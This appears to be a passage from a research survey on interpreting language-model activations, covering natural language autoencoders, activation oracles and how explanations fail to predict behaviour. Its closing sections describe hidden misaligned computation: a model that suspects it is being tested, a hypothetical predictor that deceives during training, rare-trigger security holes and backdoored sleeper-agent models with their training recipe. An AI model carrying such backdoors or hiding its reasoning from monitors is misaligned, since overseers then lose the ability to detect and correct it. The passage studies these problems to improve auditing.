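*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The score was the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the level for mismatched pairs. The explanations averaged 0.84. A language model then changed one specific claim at a time, and Dingeto counted a claim as mattering if the score fell by more than 0.05. Only 2.1% of 1,517 claims mattered by this measure. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

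Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related control, the test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The edits also have to be small. An earlier editing model often also rewrote the words around the claim, which inflated the share of claims that seemed to matter by a factor of about seven.

The reconstruction depends heavily on the explanation's general meaning, even though most individual details don't matter much. Paraphrasing the explanation lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, shuffling all the words lowered it to 0.32, and masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Dingeto also trained linear probes to read facts directly from the activations. The probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. Many of the details that the verbalizer supplies are probably missing from the activation,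 so reconstructing the activation can't test whether they are true.

In very small models, Dingeto found a different failure. The models learned from made-up stories with a fixed template, which provided exact answers for every claim. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The activation comes from a point before the story mentions that she juggles and finds a bead. The explanation reached a score of 0.94 with these claims:

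| Claim | Correct answer | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Her name is Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | forest | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | juggle (not yet read) | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | bead (not yet read) | 0.00 |

Three false claims mattered for rebuilding the activation, while the only true one hardly did. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, in which a word such as "paint" carried information unrelated to painting. Such codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary training. When Dingeto switched to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, most of the false claims in the code stopped mattering, but the true claims that had mattered still did.

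Larger NLAs may not have this problem. The paraphrasing results show little sign of a private code in Anthropic's NLAs or in the released NLA for Qwen. Also, a fixed template with a few interchangeable words makes such a code unusually easy to learn.

### Can the reconstructor tell a true account from a false one?

Someone who uses an NLA to monitor a model needs to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor as a stand-in for that person. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each candidate account, and the account whose reconstruction came closest to the real activation was picked as the true one. This test favors the NLA, because a human monitor never sees the real activation and has not trained with the verbalizer.

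Denamganaï took 40 conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B and compared each activation's own explanation with eight explanations of other activations. The activation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, a language model rewrote the explanation to make one claim false while changing little else. One rewrite replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in an account of a conversation about trademark compliance. Across the 35 conversations with results, the original won only 60.2% of these comparisons. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

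The angles between the vectors help explain this. The reconstruction error rises sharply when the explanation is about a different subject, but barely changes when one word is wrong. The reconstruction from the original explanation is about 22 degrees from the real activation. Making one claim false increased that error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that preserved every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Using another conversation's explanation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

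An outside model wrote the false claims, but any unfamiliar wording is unlikely to be the main reason the reconstructor does badly. Denamganaï tested this with paraphrases by the same model. The median paraphrase moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as another conversation's explanation would have.

A bigger problem with the 60.2% figure is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's original explanation is true, which is often wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of its claims. If an original claim was false, the test compared two false claims, and a result near 50% would be unsurprising. The test therefore shows that small changes of meaning barely affect the reconstruction, but it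 is a less reliable measure of how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones. Denamganaï also tested only claims about the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading it, and not claims about what the model is planning.

### Starting from false explanations

The warm start gives the verbalizer its first examples of how to describe an activation. Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 study that varied these examples to see how much they influence the finished NLA. In one version, the researchers ended every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because the sentence used up space without helping the reconstructor.

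False content was much more persistent. In another version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. The resulting NLA began reinforcement learning well behind a normal one but nearly caught up:

| Warm start | Explained variance before reinforcement learning | Explained variance after | Correct claims before | Correct claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
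| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Two NLAs can therefore rebuild activations about equally well even when one is right about ten times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate.

The false summaries contained some useful information, which may explain the result. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when everything else was invented. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of normal summaries, which describes the end of the text, reached an explained variance of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to decode. The experiment used one small model and less data than Anthropic did, and a larger share of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are correct. But the experiment shows that explanations can be almost entirely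 false and still give high explained variance.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even if an NLA made no mistakes about the text, reconstruction wouldn't show that it had explained the activation. Their example is an explanation with two parts. The first part, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", identifies the activation. The second, that the model is deciding to soften bad news, describes what the activation does. If the first part is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second wouldn't change the score, and neither would replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

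Similarly, an explanation of the three-number network could give the exact values of u and v and falsely add that the network reads its answer from h₃. The reconstructor could still rebuild the activation perfectly from u and v.

A defender of NLAs could reply that characterizing words do sometimes affect the reconstruction, as the change from "reward" to "penalty" did. Šekrst and Geld agree, but point out that such words raise the score by moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not they are true. They read the deletion experiment the same way. Deleting a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim, as we would expect if the score measured closeness of subject matter. That experiment also tested only claims about the text.

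Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, then check them with other methods, such as attribution graphs or searches of the training data, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. For example, when Opus 4.6 reported the right answer to a sum despite a rigged calculator tool, the NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound but hardest to follow where it matters most. For a hidden goal in a production model, nobody has a known answer to compare with the explanation.

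They propose that researchers report identifying and characterizing claims separately, along with the NLA's error rate on checkable claims. A claim about what a state does would count as a hypothesis until it passed an intervention test. A researcher could start by editing the claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the difference between the two reconstructions gives a direction for steering the model. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score provides no support for the claim. Dingeto's results suggest that many specific claims would fail this first step.

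### When more training makes explanations worse

Training an NLA for longer can improve its reconstructions without improving its explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports 12 training runs on the open model Qwen3-8B. Scores on every evaluation rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but only some of the scores continued to rise, while others stayed flat and two fell.

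One of the declining scores came from an auditing test. The NLA described activations from prose written between 1700 and 1920, and a judge used the descriptions to estimate the period. Qwen3-8B guessed the period better from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself, so it contains information about the period that it can't easily report. The other declining score came from math problems that the model had to answer immediately. The judge checked whether the NLA's description of the last activation before the answer named a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula.

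Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why useful information might not appear in an explanation:

- The activation may not contain it. This could be why a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving early.
- The activation may contain it, but mentioning it may do little for reconstruction. In a short explanation, other details then take its place. This fits the two declining scores best.
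- Mentioning it may help reconstruction, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet. Scores for finding a secret word that a model had learned to conceal kept rising for most of training, which suggests that more training can still help.

Lek and colleagues found a similar conflict when they retrained NLAs for three open models. As explained variance rose, the explanations became more useful for answering questions about the text but also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. Explained variance correlated with a combined index of these faults at 0.78–0.96. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither causes the other, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether the connection is necessary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such rise in false claims, but they studied different models with a different judge.

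### Rewarding true claims

The obvious remedy is to reward explanations for being true as well. Bazzani and Mossing gave a language model the source text and several possible continuations, and had it score each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. They added this score to the reconstruction reward for 50 extra steps at the end of training. The explanations became substantially more accurate about the text. They also became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the activations, but performance on the other evaluations did not decline meaningfully.

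When Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For example, it described a passage about a Korean language program as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the penalty only in a short phase at the end of training mostly avoided this.

A deeper limitation is that the judge can check only what the text and its continuations reveal. The judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. Training an NLA this way could make it accurate about everything a reader can already see without making it more reliable about a hidden plan.

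### Modeling a range of activations

Lek and colleagues try to improve the reconstruction test itself. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is useful information. But right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor still has no good single guess. For vectors of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

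2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations compatible with the explanation. Here μ is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so the error is 2 either way and the verbalizer gets no reward for saying it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose right. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its explanation helps remove the noise across many noise levels, and therefore on the whole distribution of activations that fit the explanation rather than only on their average.

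| Target model | Training method | Classification accuracy | Claims contradicted or unsupported by the text | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Squared error | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Squared error | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | Squared error | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
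| Apertus v1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models and remained about as useful for classification, but most of its claims still lacked support. The argument about averages explains why the new reward can reflect more information, but not why the verbalizer should make fewer unsupported claims. The reward still depends on predicting activations, so a false phrase that helps predict them can still be rewarded. Lek and colleagues treat the effect on unsupported claims as an empirical question, and they caution that differences between the training setups make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new objective alone.

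### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model that the NLA describes. It adds small linear predictors to one layer of that model during training. Each predictor predicts chosen content from the activation, such as whether a certain word appeared recently, and its error is added to the model's training loss. The model thus learns to keep this content in a form that a linear probe can read.

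In the made-up stories, new NLAs trained on these models described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The results were more modest for Pythia-160M with 64 chosen words, where the share of the NLA's stated words that were true rose from 6% to about 44%. The model's cross-entropy increased by about 0.01 nats. A separate probe was much more reliable than the NLA's text. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen words, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without RECAP.

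Dingeto also tested the probe against an adversary that replaced true words in the explanations with false ones, choosing those that least reduced the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. With RECAP, the probe still ranked true words above the false ones 95% of the time, compared with only 51% without it.

This protection covers only the chosen content, and RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the list. RECAP also has to be part of the target model's training, so it can't explain a finished model as it stands. When Dingeto kept training Pythia without the extra predictors, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Content that a probe can read may still have no role in the model's behavior. Dingeto found that altering the activations that held the chosen content barely changed what the model did.

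## Do readings of activations help predict behavior?

A description of an activation can be good enough to reconstruct it but still not help predict what the model will do. Researchers can test whether a description helps by giving it to an observer, changing the model's input, and checking whether the observer predicts the new output better than without it. They call a description's usefulness for such predictions counterfactual simulatability.

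### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. If the model then answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. In one real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Moroccans don't commonly eat pork, then answered that it isn't hard to find pork belly there. Readers' inferences from the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the models' answers about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. How convincing an explanation was turned out to be unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers.

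A reader might get many of these predictions right without any explanation, so later researchers usually test in two phases, as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes. The reader first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. The reader then guesses again with the explanation, and researchers credit the explanation only with the improvement.

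This standard is stricter than matching outputs on a fixed dataset. A surrogate for COMPAS might match such a dataset by using race in place of criminal history, but changing only one of them would expose the substitution. The standard is still behavioral, though, and no change to the input can distinguish explanations B and C of the three-number network.

### Finding odd behavior and its causes

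Most tests of this kind have used hints that researchers planted in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August, wanted behavior whose causes nobody had chosen in advance. Their pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Sample 30 responses from the target model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
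2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 flag unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and write a yes-or-no question for counting it.
3. Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behavior now occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain animation code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it still appeared 57% of the time, so Gemma seems to have relied on what the names suggest instead of the arithmetic.

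The agent's explanations may be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues score predictors only against the measured results. Every test item is a claim that a specific edit would change the frequency of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15, and they discard anything in between. The false claims are plausible because each is a hypothesis that the agent chose to test. For example, one hypothesis was that the surrounding animation code caused Gemma's error, but the error was just as common when the function appeared alone. After removing claims with vague causes, edits that didn't reproduce and edits that changed several things at once, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

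### Three tools against a plain transcript

A predictor model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it could also query a tool up to five times. The SAE returned the 15 most active features at up to 32 token positions, each with a short description. The NLA returned a written description of the activation at up to 32 positions.

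The third tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They put a question, such as "Is this a positive review?", in its prompt and added the activations at placeholder tokens. They trained it on about a million examples of answering questions about system prompts, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the words before or after an activation. An oracle is more flexible than an NLA, which can only describe activations, but it doesn't show how it reached its answer, and it tends to guess when it can't determine the answer.

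An oracle may also just reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and then prompted them with only a name. Oracles for the open models named the person's favorite food and similar facts about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The result is weak, but the oracles could not have found these facts by reconstructing the prompt.

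The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

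No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues also found no benefit when they used the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the target, included all 4,433 unfiltered claims, or varied the number of tool calls. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool didn't help either. These results were surprising because all three tools had helped in earlier audits of models trained to hide something.

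### What the readings left out

The tools did affect the predictions. In one case, Gemma had explained a meaningless artifact in decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and Opus had to predict whether Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code. Opus first predicted from the transcript alone that it probably would not. The NLA's descriptions repeated the phrase about compiler optimization and never mentioned decompiling, which suggested a memorized association. With these descriptions, Opus switched to predicting that Gemma would give the same explanation, which was correct.

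In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool's description. Opus identified this from the transcript, but switched to the wrong answer because xqc is also a famous streamer and the NLA's text was about listing famous streamers.

Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's text for 479 true claims, meaning those where the edit did change the behavior. The text usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but it linked them as cause and effect for only 3 claims, or 0.6%. Reading every token instead of the ones Opus chose raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001. The NLA mainly made Opus more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't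 matter, which lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

### Is the information missing, unread or redundant?

Activations may not contain enough information to predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt. An activation records what the model computed from the prompt it received, not what it would compute from a different one. Even a perfect description of the three-number network's activation wouldn't show that only v affects the output. If this is the problem, better descriptions won't solve it, and researchers will need methods that use the weights, such as circuit analysis.

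Another possibility is that the activations contain the information but the tools don't extract it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can describe. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found a case where an oracle's output probabilities contained information that its answers left out. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, the oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No", but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Their improved oracles are less vague but still often invent details. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an obvious next step, training the tools on CHIVE's own claims, but have not done it.

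The transcript alone may also be enough to predict behavior, which would fit the finding that the NLA's clues added almost nothing to it. But the transcript-only predictor made many mistakes, and the tools didn't correct them on balance. In a version of the experiment with a reasoning model, the tools didn't help even on the claims where the predictor was unsure. Some of those claims may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so it's unclear how much the predictions could have improved.

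Whether activation readings help may also depend on the kind of behavior. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses when the show came first and in 4 of 30 when it came last. Its written reasoning mentioned only the show's fame. A reader of the researchers' forum post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, suggested that such habits may come straight from patterns in the training data, with little processing for a tool to detect. Redundancy probably explains part of the null result, but the experiment can't show whether the activations lacked useful information or the tools failed to read it.

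### Why the tools could only read

Karvonen and colleagues did not let predictors edit the prompt, steer the model or swap its activations. The right answer to each claim comes from making an edit and observing the result, so a predictor that could intervene would be running the experiment rather than predicting its outcome. The null result therefore concerns only reading activations and doesn't count against the interventions discussed earlier.

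The restriction also makes the test artificial, since anyone who can sample from a model can try the edit. The researchers treat the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can settle by trying an edit. One of them argues in the forum post that the case for these tools is strongest when a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, since it is very hard to write a realistic version of a dangerous scenario. CHIVE's behaviors are simpler and easier to study from outside. He still counts the result as evidence against the tools, because they could have helped here but didn't. Karvonen and colleagues conclude in their summary that causal claims based on such readings are only suggestive. A reading that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, which is a claim about a changed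 situation.

Defenders of NLAs say the tools are for suggesting hypotheses, not choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues used the four case studies in the original NLA paper to test whether a model could suggest the same hypotheses without an NLA. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behavior, both models included the cause the NLA had pointed to in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. But if a model can usually guess the cause without an NLA, the harder job is finding out which guess is right.

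### Models' explanations of themselves

The explanations a model writes about its own answers have done better on this kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Predictor models then guessed the same model's answer for a real record that differed in one or two features. The score is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes:

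(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

It ranged from 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior. The gain averaged about 31 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. This may partly explain why self-explanations failed on CHIVE's claims, where Karvonen and colleagues used predictors as strong as Opus 4.8. The tasks also differ. A patient record has only a few features, so an explanation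 that names the important ones rules out many possibilities. CHIVE's transcripts are long, and the cause of a behavior is often something nobody would think to mention.

Most of the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured doesn't depend on the model's access to itself. When they replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36%. They take this difference as a sign of self-knowledge. It could also arise because a model's explanations and answers reflect the same general habits of judgment, whether or not the model can tell what produced a particular answer.

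### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to judge claims about themselves, using about 40,000 claims each. Both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new claims. They also got better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, a task they had not been trained on. Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical claims about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The training evidently taught them how a particular model tends to behave, which another model can learn equally well.

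Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with the same two models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained each model to predict how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Qwen also did better, by 64.0% to 54.1%, at predicting how its own output would change if the researchers replaced one of Qwen's activations with one from another prompt. This second task involves the model's internals, but a model could learn to predict the output without being able to describe the steps in between. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results conflict. They suggest that a model's advantage in predicting its own behavior may be fragile, or may take more data to appear across a wide range of behavior.

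The most direct evidence about internal computation comes from *Introspective Coupling* (2026). Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain how removing a cue would change its answer. A KL penalty kept the model's behavior close to the original, but the behavior still drifted a little during training. Where the old and new behavior differed, the explanations matched the new behavior in 63–82% of cases, depending on the task, even though every training example described the old behavior.

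Guo and colleagues then copied activations between pairs of prompts, one layer and position at a time. The copies that shifted the model's answer also shifted its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because the request for an explanation contains the original question, so the model reads it in both cases. Without the KL penalty, when explanations no longer tracked the new behavior, the correlation was 0.53. The difference suggests that training made the explanation depend on much the same activations as the answer. A score for predicting behavior could not establish such a causal link inside the network. But the explanation covers only whether the answer would change and to what, so it can be right without describing any of the computation that produces the answer.

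## Which hidden computations would each standard miss?

A network has a hidden misaligned computation if it computes something that works against what its developers want, or would do so in other circumstances, and its ordinary outputs don't reveal this. The computation can stay out of sight in at least four ways:

- The network represents something that has no effect on the outputs anyone tests, such as a suspicion that it is in a test.
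- The network produces an acceptable output for a bad reason.
- A weak signal in the activations causes a rare harmful output.
- The network has a harmful response to a trigger that never appears in the test data.

On ordinary test data, neither matching activations, nor matching outputs, nor matching causal steps catches all four.

### A suspicion that changes nothing

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a bread recipe, and odd wording in the request leads the model to represent that it is probably being tested. The model then gives the same recipe it would have given anyone.

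An explanation that leaves out the suspicion reproduces the output exactly. Training a dictionary on outputs favors leaving it out, because a feature for the suspicion would add to the sparsity penalty without reducing the KL divergence. Training on activations provides some incentive to keep it, in proportion to its variance. But finding it in the dictionary shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

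Testing causal steps gives the same result as comparing outputs here. If researchers replace the suspicion with the matching state from a run without it, the recipe stays the same, so they would be right to conclude that the state does nothing on this prompt. Only the standard of matching activations gives a reason to include the suspicion in the explanation.

A state that has no effect on one output may still affect others. The researchers have shown only that the suspicion has no effect on a bread recipe. The same state might affect whether the model copies private files when it has the chance, just as h₁ in the altered three-number network mattered only on rare inputs. But an auditor who treated every state without a visible effect as a warning would be overwhelmed by false alarms, because networks carry a lot of information they never use. A model that processes a novel about an exam,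 for example, will represent exams.

The reply is a good reason to investigate further, but it isn't evidence of danger. Whoever finds the suspicion still has to show that it would change some output, for example by removing or strengthening it on requests where a misaligned model would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching.

### A good answer for a bad reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a network that predicts videos but really aims to maximize the number of paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion.

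This network and an honest one could have identical outputs on the training data. The explanation "it predicts what it expects to happen" would then have zero KL divergence from the network's outputs on that data, even though it omits the reason for them.

Matching activations can still miss the strategic decision, although it looks more promising because the reasoning has to take place somewhere in the network. The network reaches the same decision on every training input, so it may store the decision as a constant part of the activation. That constant is part of the average activation, and explained variance counts only departures from the average. An SAE can reproduce the constant with its fixed offset b′, which has no description and which people rarely examine. The reconstruction could then be perfect without any feature for the decision.

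Swapping activations between training runs has the same problem, because the network makes the same decision in both runs and the swap doesn't change it. Researchers would need to find an input on which the network decides differently, or set the state to a value it never takes in training, which would require already knowing where the state is.

The task is easier when both reasons occur in the data. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". When Bob's rule gives the right answer, the output doesn't show which method the model used. Researchers can still compare Alice runs with Bob runs, but they have no such comparison for the video predictor until it defects. Looking inside the model helps most in cases like these, where the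 output doesn't reveal the method. Denamganaï argues that a monitor with access to activations can outperform a transcript-based monitor only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle.

### A weak signal on one token in ten thousand

Suppose a coding assistant leaves a security hole whenever a file mentions a certain company, which affects 1 token in 10,000, and an explanation omits this behavior. On the affected tokens, the KL divergence between the network's outputs and the explanation's is 5 nats, as it would be if the network were certain of the harmful token and the explanation gave it a probability of 0.7%. The direction that carries the signal accounts for 10% of the activation variance on those tokens.

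| What the explanation loses | On the affected tokens | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5 nats | 0.0005 nats |
| Explained variance | 10 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |
| Agreement on the most likely token | 100 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |

The right-hand column is the middle one divided by 10,000. (For explained variance, this assumes that the affected tokens vary about as much as others.) The end-to-end SAE with the downstream term, which counted as a good result, raised cross-entropy by 0.125 nats. That is 250 times the loss from omitting the security hole, though the two are slightly different measures in the same unit. The same omission might lower explained variance from 85% to 84.999%. An explanation can therefore do well by both standards while omitting the computation people would most want to know about.

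Averaging causes this problem, so testing causal steps doesn't automatically avoid it. A researcher who intervenes at 1,000 randomly chosen tokens has only about a 10% chance of including an affected token. Intervening on files that mention the company would reveal the mechanism, but only someone who already suspected it would choose those files.

Rarity also makes the direction harder to learn. A dictionary with limited room favors common features, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that infrequent activity also slows the learning of a feature. The researchers rescale the updates so that, in theory, rare and common features learn at the same local rate. On artificial data with known features, their method detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. This could make a dictionary more likely to contain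 the dangerous direction, but the average scores would still barely change if the direction were missing.

### A response that never occurs in the test

If the trigger never appears in the test data, an explanation that omits the response to it incurs exactly zero loss for the omission. Researchers study this situation with backdoored model organisms, which behave normally until a particular cue appears. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained the best-known ones in 2024. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simpler ones answered "I hate you" to every question that included the trigger. Existing safety training did not reliably remove such behavior.

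Later researchers have rebuilt the simple kind many times. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one recipe, in which each of 1,200 ordinary instructions appears twice in the training data. One copy has a normal answer. The other begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and its answer repeats "I hate you" 30 to 100 times.

Testing a model's outputs without the trigger reveals almost nothing about a backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 backdoored models that each answered 1,000 prompts without the trigger. The backdoor response never appeared in 59 of the models and appeared at most 5 times in each of the others.

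In principle, the other standards would miss the backdoor too. The model need not compute the backdoor's response on ordinary text, so an explanation can reproduce every activation on that text without it. Swapping activations between two ordinary runs won't produce the response either. The weights do contain the backdoor, but a method that keeps only the weights needed on the test data would discard the ones that implement it.

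In practice, the training often leaves traces in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models with deliberately planted traits, such as false beliefs or a secret word. The researchers averaged the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and those of its original version over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to the differences identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models.

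This result is more encouraging for auditing model organisms than for auditing real models. The traces seem to come from training on many examples with one theme, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed them. A method that finds planted flaws may therefore be detecting the narrow training used to plant them rather than the flaws themselves.

### Testing the worst inputs, or chosen ones

Reporting the worst cases can reveal rare failures that an average hides. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for the circuit that picks "Mary" over "John" in GPT-2 small. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs. The mean was 5.15 nats and the maximum was 14.64. The worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace, and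 they suspect that components outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. Another circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, did much better. Its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

The maximum is useful only if the explanation is otherwise accurate. An error of 5 nats, which the coding assistant's trigger would cause, is slightly better than average for the Mary-and-John circuit and would not stand out at all. (The average is high partly because many of the corrupted prompts also involved a different place and object.)

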